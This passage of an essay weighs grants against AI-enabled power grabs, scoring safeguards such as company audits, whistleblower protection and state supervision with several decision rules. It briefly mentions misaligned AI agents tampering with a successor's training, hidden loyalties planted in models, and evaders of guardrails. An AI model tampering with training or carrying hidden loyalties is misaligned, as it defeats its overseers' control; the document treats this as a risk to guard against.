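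Plotters will not report themselves accurately, so independent auditors need enough access to check the disclosures. Some details cannot be public because they would help foreign rivals or terrorists. But if only the executive branch sees the full version, the head of government will know who has powerful AI and nobody outside the executive branch will. To avoid this, Forethought would share the information with several legislators from each major party, as well as with company employees and independent experts.

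Whistleblowers can reveal what official disclosures leave out. Protecting them with a secure channel and safeguards against retaliation could help against any plot that has human witnesses. There will be fewer witnesses as AI replaces staff. For example, a company leader who uses only AI systems to design weapons has no human designers who might talk. Whistleblower protection is therefore probably worth most in the next few years.

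Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This could backfire badly, because a regime could change what the systems report and use them to inform on their users.

### State supervision of companies

A state can force a company to admit inspectors and can shut down a project, which no charity's auditors can do. This makes state supervision the most powerful safeguard on the list against a company seizing power. But it could also help government officials seize power. Inspectors could learn how to get around a model's guardrails. A leader could offer to approve a company's next product in return for a version that obeys the leader. And if the government blocked a model's public release but kept using the model itself, it would gain exclusive access.

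Proposals in the US Congress show that the details matter. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

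Evaluators working inside a company might notice a secret project that outside auditors would miss. Requiring approval before release would let the government check a model before the army or anyone else came to depend on it. However, a rule that covered only public releases would not stop a chief executive from using an unreleased model in a plot.

In a government grab, the people seizing control would hold the same powers, because the Commerce Department is part of the executive branch and its evaluators would ultimately work for the president. The department already has considerable power without these bills, as its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states would keep some authority, but a state law cannot easily restrain a president who controls the regulator.

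A different design could reduce the harm or even reverse it. Evaluators could report to the department and to both parties in Congress at the same time, and courts could quickly review any decision to block a model. The regulator's head could serve a fixed term that the president could not cut short. If a funder likes supervision but fears the government, it could pay for work on these clauses. In the running example, the grant being scored promotes supervision roughly as the bills propose it.

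### Spreading access, compute and understanding

Sharing access to AI capabilities prevents a small group from having much better AI for strategy or hacking than everyone else. How widely to share depends on the capability. Forethought would make strategic advice widely available, but would first give hacking capabilities to the people who defend critical systems. It would keep military capabilities restricted and have several government bodies oversee them. Shared access helps against both kinds of power grab, because a legislature or an opposition party with good AI can see what a plotter is doing and respond. It helps less against slow erosion, where people may have excellent AI but no economic leverage. Sharing could backfire if terrorists or a foreign government also gained access.

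Building data centres in several democracies would stop one country from controlling most of the world's AI. This would help most in the scenario the funder has set aside, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies. It would protect less against a power grab by a company if the same few companies operated all the data centres. The funder could not afford to build any, and Longview has called for research on where compute should go. The investment could backfire if a host country later became an autocracy and kept the hardware.

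AI tools for citizens are aimed at slow erosion. Longview Philanthropy imagines every journalist, judge and legislative staffer with the equivalent of an expert research team, and expects the market to supply too few such tools. They might help people see that their influence was declining while their incomes rose, but they would do little against a rapid coup. They could also make matters worse if the underlying model favoured the company that built it, since people would trust the tool more than an advertisement. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models anyone can download show the same reluctance to help people organise around Chinese politics, so a tool built on one of them could fail the citizens who most needed it.

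### Effects on the risk of AI takeover

The funder should also consider how a safeguard affects the chance that AI systems seize power. Audits and strong internal security reduce both this risk and the risk of a human power grab. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the threats to a model's integrity, because such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor. Controls that stop a chief executive from altering a model single-handedly would make such tampering harder too. Law-following AI should also help, provided the training works. There is some evidence that models already refuse other AI systems more often than they refuse people. In Martorell and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a model refused to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

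The effect of spreading AI around is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no competitors. But it thinks wider access could let society use AI for defence, if developers can make the models safe enough to share. State supervision has a stronger case here than against power concentration. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

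The points in the running example do not cover AI takeover. Including it would require weighing one catastrophe against another, and few advisers would agree on the weights. The funder can instead mark each option with a plus, a minus or a question mark for its effect on takeover risk, and reconsider any option that scores well on power concentration but has a minus.

### The payoff table

The example reduces these safeguards to four options. "Company audits" includes the security measures that bind executives. "Limits on state AI" covers government and military AI, including requirements that it follow the law, and "transparency" includes protection for whistleblowers. The example leaves out shared access because its profile resembles that of transparency, with an added risk of misuse. It also leaves out compute, which matters most in the scenario held in reserve, and citizens' tools, which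 mainly address one scenario.

The scores below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each row shows what happens if all 10 million dollars go to that option.

| Option | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Limits on state AI | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Transparency | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| State supervision | 12 | −6 | 2 |

A point represents the same reduction in risk in every column. The scores do not account for how likely each scenario is, because the decision rule covers that. They also do not account for how plotters might change their route in response to a safeguard.

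Company audits score 10 against a company grab because they target the planting of hidden loyalties, a step that such a plot may depend on. Their poor detection rates are partly a reason to fund them, since better methods and better access could both raise those rates. Audits score 3 against a government grab because officials might plant a hidden loyalty themselves or use a company to do it. State supervision scores 12 against a company grab, slightly higher than audits, because a government can require access that a private auditor can only request.

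Limits on state AI score 9 rather than 10 against a government power grab because a leader could repeal some of them on the way to power. They score 1 against one by a company because they require several suppliers. They score 3 against slow erosion because they keep officials' decisions on record and keep government AI out of party politics.

Transparency gets middling scores in every scenario because disclosure helps people notice a problem but doesn't stop it. It scores highest of the safeguards in the slow erosion scenario, where none of them helps much.

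The signs and the order of the scores have better support than their sizes. An adviser could reasonably change the 10 to a 7, but would need a new argument to claim that limits on the army's AI do more against a company than audits of the company's models, or that a regulator under a president's control restrains that president.

### Asking experts for ranges

A real funder would replace these figures with estimates from a dozen or so experts. The experts should include people who know armies, legislatures and company security as well as AI, because each group will see different ways for a safeguard to fail.

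The questions have to describe a specific scenario and grant, because people asked only "How good are audits?" will each imagine a different grant. After the description, the question can be "Out of 1,000 cases in which a company leader attempts this, how many succeed without the grant, and how many with it?" The difference between the two numbers is the payoff, and dividing all the payoffs by the same constant turns them into points.

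Each expert privately gives, in this order, the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes first makes people less likely to settle on one number and put a narrow band around it. The funder then converts the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 6 points and they are 60 percent confident in a range of 4 to 8. A simple conversion multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a 90 percent range of 3 to 9. The experts then compare reasons and answer again in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. This is roughly the IDEA protocol, a method of expert elicitation that ecologists use.

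Averages need care when experts disagree about whether a safeguard helps or harms. Suppose some think state supervision would make a government grab much easier, while others think it would make one slightly harder. They may be imagining different regulators. The funder can check by asking for one score if the head of government controls the regulator and another if the regulator is independent. Say the experts agree on −10 for the first case and +2 for the second. If they put the chance of control at two thirds, the average is ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 2 = −6, the figure in the table. The average would be positive only if the chance of control were below one sixth.

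This is more useful to the funder than −6, because the funder can investigate who would appoint and dismiss the regulator. There are no past AI-enabled coups to check the experts against, but the funder can ask them to forecast related events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a bill's final text gives Congress direct access to the evaluators' reports, or how often auditors find the planted loyalties in a new experiment. If an expert forecasts these events badly, the funder should widen that expert's ranges on the other questions.

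## Choosing a decision rule

No option in the payoff table is best in every scenario, and none dominates another. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one, in which case the funder could discard the dominated option. Here, state supervision, limits on state AI and transparency each score highest in one scenario, and none of them matches company audits in all three.

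The funder therefore needs a rule for comparing the options. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, which lead to different choices for this table. In the formulas, *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff of option *c* in scenario *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that scenario.

### Five rules applied to the table

Expected value is the oldest rule. It goes back to letters about games of chance that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654. The funder multiplies each payoff by the probability of its scenario, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total:

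maximise over *c*: Σ *p*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*)

The usual rationale is that someone who makes many unrelated choices this way will do best on average, provided the probabilities are right. The two advisers' beliefs (30/50/20 and 50/30/20 for company grab, government grab and slow erosion) give these totals:

| Option | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 3.0 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 | 5.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 6.1 |
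| Limits on state AI | 0.3 + 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.4 | 0.5 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 3.8 |
| Transparency | 1.5 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 4.8 | 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 4.8 |
| State supervision | 3.6 − 3.0 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 6.0 − 1.8 + 0.4 = 4.6 |

The first adviser would fund limits on state AI, and the second would fund audits. Both give transparency 4.8 because it works equally well against either kind of power grab.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule for people who have no probabilities to use. Under maximin, the funder finds each option's worst payoff and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest:

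maximise over *c*: the minimum over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)

The worst payoffs are 1 for audits, 1 for limits on state AI, 4 for transparency and −6 for state supervision. The funder chooses transparency, which guarantees at least 4 points if the scores are right.

In a 1951 review of Wald's 1950 book, Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". An example in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) supports his criticism. A doctor who uses maximin to choose between two treatments will ignore the results of a clinical trial, whatever they are.

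Maximin also depends on what the funder counts as a payoff. The table's scores are reductions in risk. Suppose the funder scored the remaining danger instead, and a company grab started 20 points worse than the other scenarios. Every payoff in the company column would fall by 20. State supervision would then have the best worst case, at −8, compared with −10 for audits, −15 for transparency and −19 for limits on state AI. The funder would switch to the one option that makes a government grab easier, although nothing about the safeguards had changed. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a similar problem in energy planning, where the cost of building hydrogen infrastructure could determine a worst-case plan for power stations even though no decision about power stations affects that cost.

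Savage suggested comparing each payoff with the best one available in the same scenario. The shortfall is the regret, and under minimax regret the funder chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over *c*: the maximum over *s* of [the maximum over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*), minus *w*(*c*, *s*)]

The best available payoffs are 12 against a company grab, 9 against a government grab and 4 against slow erosion. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives the regrets:

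| Option | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Limits on state AI | 11 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Transparency | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| State supervision | 0 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

The funder chooses audits, which never fall more than 6 points short of the best grant. Transparency scores well in every scenario, but it falls 7 points short of state supervision against a power grab by a company. So a measure with solid scores everywhere is not always the minimax-regret choice.

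Adding 20 points of danger to a whole column leaves every regret the same, so minimax regret avoids the measurement problem that affects maximin. It may also do slightly better on average. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. A gain of about 4 percent on artificial problems is weak evidence about grants. But Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which network projects to start.

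The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. The funder chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for each option's best payoff and gives the remaining weight to its worst:

maximise over *c*: α × (best payoff of *c*) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of *c*)

With equal weights, audits score (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, limits on state AI (9 + 1)/2 = 5, transparency (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 and state supervision (12 − 6)/2 = 3, so the funder chooses audits. The funder would choose transparency if α were below 3/8 and state supervision if α were above 7/9. The funder cannot determine α from evidence about AI or coups, because α reflects the funder's temperament.

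The Hurwicz rule also ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. If audits scored 10 instead of 3 against a government grab, their Hurwicz score would still be 5.5. A philosophy blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), shows that this follows from four axioms that each look harmless. Under one, it should not matter which scenario has which payoff. Under another, merging two scenarios should not matter if each option being compared has the same payoff in both. The post's author likes Hurwicz's approach but now finds the focus on best and worst cases too restrictive.

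Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize for research on decisions in organisations, doubted that people could optimise in the way these rules require. In a 1955 article that Dominitz and Manski quote, Simon called human rationality at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the kind found in theoretical models. Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means setting a standard that is good enough and accepting an option that meets it. For the funder, the standard could be a minimum payoff *t* in every scenario:

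accept any *c* for which *w*(*c*, *s*) ≥ *t* in every *s*

If *t* is 3, only transparency qualifies. If it is 1, audits and limits on state AI qualify too, and the funder takes whichever it examines first. If it is 5, nothing qualifies. A board can understand this rule quickly, but nearly all the judgement goes into choosing *t*.

### When a rejected option changes the choice

With the settings used so far, none of the five rules leads the funder to state supervision, so suppose the funder crosses it off the list. The other options keep the same expected values, worst payoffs and Hurwicz scores, but their regrets change because the best available payoff against a company grab falls from 12 to 10.

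| Option | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Limits on state AI | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Transparency | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Now the funder chooses transparency. It preferred audits before only because of an option that it did not want.

Removing another rejected option reverses the choice again. Without limits on state AI, the best payoff against a government grab is only 5. The largest regret is then 3 for audits and 5 for transparency, so audits win. A small change in a score can also reverse the choice. If state supervision stayed on the list but scored below 11 instead of 12 against a company grab, transparency would beat audits. The score of 12 is a guess that few experts could defend to within a point.

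These reversals violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom which says that adding or removing an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954 and considered it very serious. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had already compared the main rules by the axioms they satisfy. Maximin avoids these reversals but has a different flaw. Its choice can change in response to something that affects every option equally, as the 20 points of extra danger showed.

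Anderson and Zachary worry that applicants could exploit the weakness. Suppose an organisation wants money for limits on state AI, which rank last among the three options. It could submit a second proposal that would score 15 against a government grab and −10 in the other two scenarios. The funder would never choose this decoy under minimax regret, but adding it raises the regret of every option that does poorly against a government grab. The largest regrets become 9 for limits on state AI, 10 for transparency, 12 for audits and 20 for the decoy, so the organisation gets its grant. Anderson and Zachary prove that a suitable decoy exists for any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario.

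*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding a dominated option cannot change the minimax-regret choice. A decoy can change it only if it beats every existing option in some scenario, so the funder can easily spot the proposals that need checking.

Defenders of minimax regret have two main replies. Manski argues that obeying the independence axiom is no virtue in itself and that what matters is whether breaking it leads to worse results. Minimax regret never forces anyone to accept a dominated option, because an option that alone has the smallest maximum regret cannot be dominated. Jörg Stoye replaces the axiom with weaker ones. Under one of these, a new option may change the choice only if the decision maker selects it or if it beats all the existing options in some scenario. Anderson and Zachary recount that Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. *Axioms for minimax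 regret choice correspondences* (Stoye 2011) also proposes treating failures of independence as the mark of ambiguity, so that a reversal shows that the person choosing lacks firm probabilities, as the funder does.

These replies make it hard to dismiss minimax regret as incoherent, but the funder still has to decide which options to compare. Audits and transparency both pass Manski's test because neither is dominated, so the funder needs a separate justification for the list of options. Falling 7 points short of state supervision is a real loss only if the funder would have been willing to fund it.

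In the running example, the funder is not willing to accept the −6 for state supervision, which means that the grant could help bring about a government power grab, so it drops that option from here on. A portfolio might offset the harm, but the funder does not want to depend on a second grant to repair damage done by the first. That leaves audits, limits on state AI and transparency, with transparency as the minimax-regret choice. A funder that prefers a regulator independent of the head of government could score it as a new option, but would have to recalculate all the regrets. It is best to settle the list of options before working out which one wins, so that nobody can trim it to get a favoured result.

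### The case for using probabilities anyway

A Bayesian would say that the funder caused this problem by avoiding probabilities. An option's expected value does not depend on the payoffs of other options, so adding a third option cannot change the order of the first two. Savage, who proposed minimax regret, later gave the best-known argument for the Bayesian side. In 1954 he published axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities.

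Anderson and Zachary prove a related result about rules that rank three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets and never reward higher regret. Any such rule that also satisfies the independence axiom is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. So a funder cannot fix minimax regret's violation of independence by combining the regrets differently, unless it accepts a rule that is equivalent to using probabilities.

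Probabilities also weaken the case for transparency. Both advisers give slow erosion a 20 percent chance. At that figure, transparency is never the best option on average, however the funder divides the other 80 percent. It comes closest at about 35 percent for a company grab and 45 percent for a government grab, where it averages 4.8, compared with 5.05 for audits and 5.0 for limits on state AI. Transparency can have the highest average only if the funder gives slow erosion at least a 28 percent chance. A funder that chooses transparency at a lower probability accepts less protection on average in return for a better worst case.

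Minimax regret is even less sensitive to slow erosion. No option has its largest regret in that scenario, whether or not state supervision is on the list. A funder who thought slow erosion was 90 percent likely would therefore get the same answer as one who thought it almost impossible. This is a strange result for anyone with a view about which scenarios are likely.

The Bayesian still has to explain where the probabilities come from. Equal weights give results that depend on how the funder divides the scenarios. With three scenarios, audits and transparency have the same average, 14/3 or about 4.7. But if the funder split the company grab into two versions with identical payoffs and gave all four scenarios 25 percent, audits would average 6 and transparency 4.75. Statisticians have proposed other default probabilities for people without firm beliefs, but as Manski points out, they do not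 agree on which to use, and the choice affects the decision.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether reasonable people always act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events. He used an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Given a choice between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning $100 if a black one is, most people bet on red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black. The second suggests the opposite, because both options win on yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, a tendency known as ambiguity aversion.

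In *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg noted that the familiar alternatives, including minimax, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret, do not fit this pattern either. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that does fit it. The decision maker keeps a set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest average payoff across the set. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. The lowest average winnings are about $33 for red and $0 for black in the first choice, and about $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow" in the second. The rule therefore leads to red and then "black or yellow", which are the popular choices.

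To allow this, Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened one of the axioms behind expected utility. Under that axiom, someone who prefers A to B should normally still prefer A after both are mixed with the same third option. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that they require this only when the third option gives the same outcome in every scenario. A third option that does well where B fails could be a useful hedge for B and add little to A, so it may be reasonable to prefer the mixture with B.

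The funder has a good reason to use a set of probabilities. The advisers' figures come from gut estimates, so a range of 30 to 50 percent describes what they know more accurately than any one number in it. This is a better argument than treating ambiguity aversion as a reason in itself, to which a Bayesian can fairly reply that Ellsberg showed only how people choose, and that their choices may be mistaken.

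To apply the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, the funder can hold the probability of slow erosion at 20 percent, vary that of a company grab from 30 to 50 percent, and assign the rest to a government grab. Across that range, the lowest average score is 4.8 for transparency, 4.7 for audits and 3.8 for limits on state AI. Transparency therefore ranks first under the rule, but its lead over audits is a tenth of a point, which is meaningless when the scores could be off by several points.

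Regret separates audits and transparency more clearly. Audits fall 0.7 short of the best average under the first adviser's beliefs (5.4 − 4.7) and are the best option under the second's. Transparency falls up to 1.3 short (6.1 − 4.8), and limits on state AI up to 2.3 (6.1 − 3.8). Audits therefore have the smallest maximum regret, whereas transparency had it when the funder used no probabilities. The ranking changes because the range of probabilities, though wide, rules out the cases in which audits do worst, such as one where a government power grab is certain.

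Ranking options by their regret over a range of beliefs can still depend on which other options are available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who is indifferent between three moves but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third becomes unavailable. Under the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, removing an option never changes the ranking of the others. The problem does not arise in the running example, because audits still rank first if the funder removes either of the other options or restores state supervision.

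### What belongs in the table

Dominitz and Manski's paper on artificial superintelligence, first drafted in September 2025, treats expected value, maximin and minimax regret as reasonable ways to choose, with no expert consensus on which is best. Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing, because an option's largest regret measures how far from the best choice it could turn out to be, but they do not recommend a single rule. The paper is mainly about missing data, such as unanswered surveys, and whether AI will handle the problem better than people do.

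Their stronger advice is to make the list of scenarios realistic, without claiming unfounded certainty or ignoring credible information. A list that is too short can make a useful option look dominated. If the funder left out the government grab, for example, transparency would beat limits on state AI in both remaining scenarios, 5 to 1 and 4 to 3, and the funder would discard the limits, which may be its best protection against a president. If the list is too long, a far-fetched scenario can keep a poor option in contention.

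By November 2026 the same researchers considered this advice "too loose" because it gave no practical way to decide what is realistic. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes giving each scenario a degree of membership, μ(*s*), from 0 (impossible) to 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so the funder can raise one without lowering another. The funder then multiplies each regret by the scenario's degree of membership and looks for the largest result.

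With full membership for every scenario, the rule picks transparency from the three-option list, as the ordinary rule does. If the funder lowers the government grab's membership to 0.8, the largest regret for audits falls from 6 to 4.8 while transparency's stays at 5, so the rule picks audits. This version lets the funder express doubt about a scenario without deleting it. But nobody can say what evidence would justify 0.8 instead of 0.9, and at 0.9 the rule would still pick transparency. Dominitz and Manski leave it to future research whether people find the idea useful.

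They also show that the same adjustment can make maximin fail. If the funder ruled out slow erosion by giving it a membership of 0, every payoff in that column would become 0. All the other payoffs on the three-option list are positive, so every option's worst payoff would be 0, and maximin would give the funder no way to choose among them.

Their paper also allows for a scenario that nobody has listed. The funder cannot score options in that scenario but may be able to set limits on how well or badly each could do, though this would take judgement too.

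### Matching the rule to the funder

Maximizing expected value suits a large foundation that makes many grants on unrelated problems and has advisers who roughly agree. Good luck on some grants will tend to offset bad luck on others. The case for it is weaker for a funder that spends its entire budget on power concentration, since a single scenario may determine whether all of its grants succeed or fail.

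If advisers can agree on ranges but not on single figures, the funder can compare each option's lowest average and its maximum shortfall from the best average. This takes little more work than calculating expected value and shows whether the disagreement matters. In the running example, audits and transparency have almost the same lowest average, but audits have a smaller maximum shortfall.

Minimax regret fits a funder that cannot agree even on ranges and will have to defend its choice afterwards. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians for that reason, and *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets the worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might owe. Foundation trustees are in a similar position if a journalist later asks why they did not fund the obvious safeguard. They should fix the list of options first, then repeat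 the calculation with each rejected option removed. If the winner changes, as it does here, they should record that with the decision.

Maximin makes sense when falling below some level of protection would be disastrous and nobody else will provide that level. The only major funder in a country might use it for this reason. A small funder among several has less need to, because the others may already be guarding against the worst case. Either funder should check that its choice would stay the same if it measured payoffs differently.

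A board with little time can use satisficing if it can justify a minimum standard before seeing the scores. The Hurwicz rule is harder to recommend, since nothing in the problem determines α, which sets the balance between the best and worst cases. The rule is more useful for working out how optimistic someone must be to favour an option. For instance, a trustee who still wanted state supervision would need to put more than 7/9 of the weight on its best case.

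## Splitting the budget

Under each rule so far, the funder puts the whole 10 million dollars into one option. The funder can also divide the money, and people recommend this for different reasons. Splitting can limit the largest regret and make the result less variable. It can also raise the average result if the first few million dollars spent on a safeguard do more good than the last few. These reasons lead to different splits, and a funder can accept one without accepting the others.

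The calculations on regret and variance below assume that half the money buys half the points.

### Limiting regret

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone will live or everyone will die. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half will survive. Manski thinks one could reasonably defend either policy.

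Minimax regret favours the split. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general result for two options, A and B. Let M(A) be the largest amount by which A beats B in any scenario, and M(B) the largest amount by which B beats A. The largest regret is smallest when the share of B is

M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

If each option beats the other in at least one scenario, both get some of the money. The larger share goes to the option whose neglect would do more harm.

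Suppose the funder gives a share *a* to company audits and the rest to limits on state AI. Against a company grab the best payoff is 10 and the split earns 10*a* + 1(1 − *a*), so the regret is 9(1 − *a*). Against a government grab the best payoff is 9 and the split earns 3*a* + 9(1 − *a*), so the regret is 6*a*. Raising *a* lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

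9(1 − *a*) = 6*a*, which gives *a* = 0.6

Manski's formula gives the same answer. Audits beat the limits by up to 9 points and the limits beat audits by up to 6, and 9/(9 + 6) is 60 percent. The formula compares only two options, but the funder is also considering transparency, which is the best option in slow erosion. The split's regret there is 1 + 2*a*, or 2.2 points. That is below 3.6, so the split doesn't change.

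| Allocation | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Limits on state AI alone | 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency alone | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 60% audits, 40% limits | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Adding some transparency to the split would not help, because the funder's largest regrets are in the two kinds of grab, and a dollar buys less protection against either when spent on transparency than when spent on the split. Transparency does better against slow erosion, but the funder's regret there is already smaller.

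Rebalancing the other two options cannot avoid this. If the company grab gets 40 percent of the weight and the government grab 60 percent, the weighted average regret is 3.6 for audits (0.6 × 6), 3.6 for the limits (0.4 × 9) and 4.4 for transparency (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4). A portfolio with a share *t* in transparency therefore averages 3.6 + 0.8*t*, and its largest regret cannot be lower than its average. With 10 percent in transparency, the funder can reduce the largest regret only to 3.68. Transparency would belong in the portfolio only if it scored above 5.8 against both grabs instead of 5. That difference is less than a point, so the funder should not treat transparency's zero share as firm.

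The split's worst payoff is only 1.8 points, in slow erosion, where transparency gives 4. A funder using maximin would put the whole budget into transparency, because moving any money out of it lowers the worst payoff.

Both advisers would still prefer the split to transparency. It averages 4.98 points under the first adviser's beliefs and 5.18 under the second's, while transparency averages 4.8 under either. Their preference depends on the 20 percent probability they both give to slow erosion. If they raised that probability and kept the relative odds of the two grabs the same, the first would switch to transparency at about 26 percent and the second at about 32 percent. Someone persuaded by the argument for gradual disempowerment could easily put the probability of slow erosion above both figures.

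The 60 percent figure also ignores probabilities. A funder who assumes the truth lies somewhere between the two advisers can apply Manski's formula to the averages instead. Audits average 2.3 points more than the limits under the second adviser's beliefs and 0.7 points less under the first's, so audits get 2.3/(2.3 + 0.7), or about 77 percent of the budget. That split falls at most 0.54 points short of the best average, while audits alone can fall 0.7 short.

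A funder who fully trusted one adviser would have no reason to split the budget. Manski shows that a planner who maximises expected welfare gives everything to the option with the higher average result, if welfare rises in proportion to results. For the first adviser, that option is limits on state AI, at 5.4 points, so the 60/40 split lowers the average result by 0.42 points. The funder accepts this loss as a kind of insurance against the adviser being wrong.

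The X-pox example makes the insurance look better than it is. The health agency treats many people, so a split guarantees that half of them live, but the funder has only one world. If a company leader attempts a takeover, the split will have bought 6.4 points of protection instead of 1 or 10, but the attempt will still either succeed or fail. Manski raises a related difficulty with climate policy. A government could apply different emissions rules to different households, but every household's emissions affect the same planet.

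### Reducing variance

Under the first adviser's beliefs, limits on state AI have the highest average, but their results range from 1 to 9 points depending on the scenario. Their standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average, is 3.67, compared with 3.55 for audits. The two options tend to do well in different scenarios, so their correlation is negative, at about −0.64 on a scale from −1 (one always rises as the other falls) to 1 (they move together).

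An even split between them earns 5.5, 6 and 2 points in the three scenarios, with an average of 5.05 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The funder gives up 0.35 points on average and removes more than half of the variation. Much of this reduction comes from the negative correlation between the two options. If they had been uncorrelated, the same split would have had a standard deviation of 2.55.

It is less obvious why a philanthropist should want this. People saving for retirement dislike variance because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. The funder's points measure reductions in risk to everyone, and a safeguard that removes ten points does twice as much good as one that removes five. On that view, giving up 0.35 points is a loss, and a steadier result has no value in itself.

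There are also indirect reasons to split the budget. A foundation whose only programme turned out to be irrelevant might lose its donors and staff, and with them its chance to do better next time. This could matter a great deal to a new foundation, but trustees should be honest about how much of the budget they want to spend on the foundation's own survival.

Climate philanthropy offers a better argument. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report for the giving adviser Founders Pledge, recommends "robust diversification". This means choosing grants whose uncertainties are negatively correlated and paying special attention to the scenarios where the most damage would occur, because extra effort is particularly valuable there. The aim is to have working projects in those scenarios, and low variance is only a by-product.

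Ackva and colleagues describe what happened when climate philanthropists did not hedge. Left-leaning American climate groups and the large environmental organisations received at least ten times as much funding as right-of-centre groups. Philanthropists had built a movement suited to favourable political conditions, and in 2025 the second Trump administration cut energy innovation projects, repealed tax credits and obstructed permits for renewable energy. Founders Pledge had advised donors in 2021 to hedge against such a reversal, but admits that it took until 2023 to invest heavily in work that addressed the political risks.

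The same report warns that grants can look more diverse than they are. Splitting a climate budget between the United States and the European Union does little to reduce risk if a political backlash hits both at once.

The example's correlation of −0.64 reflects only which scenario comes about, but audits and limits on state AI could also fail together, since both may need the same legislature to turn research into rules. If every scenario carries a 20 percent chance that political dysfunction keeps both grants from achieving anything, the correlation weakens to about −0.18. The funder could recover some of the diversification by supporting work in more than one country, work that has allies in more than one party, and measures that companies or armies can adopt without new laws.

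### Diminishing returns

Someone who cares only about the average result can still have good reason to split the budget, because later grants for the same work tend to achieve less. The best audit team gets the first grant, the next best gets the second, and eventually the money goes to people who would prefer to work on something else. This is a serious limit in a field this small, because spending the whole budget on audits in one year could require five or more good audit teams.

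Diminishing returns are easy to confuse with a dislike of variance, because something levels off in both cases. Diminishing returns mean that the tenth million dollars buys fewer points than the first, whereas someone who dislikes variance values the tenth point less than the first. The difference matters because a funder can investigate diminishing returns by finding out how many good teams there are, but how to value the tenth point is an ethical question.

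To see the effect, suppose that each option's payoff grows with the square root of its share of the budget. A quarter of the money then buys half of the full effect. If *m* is an option's average payoff with the whole budget and *x* is its share, the funder wants to

maximise Σ *m*√*x*, with the shares adding up to 1

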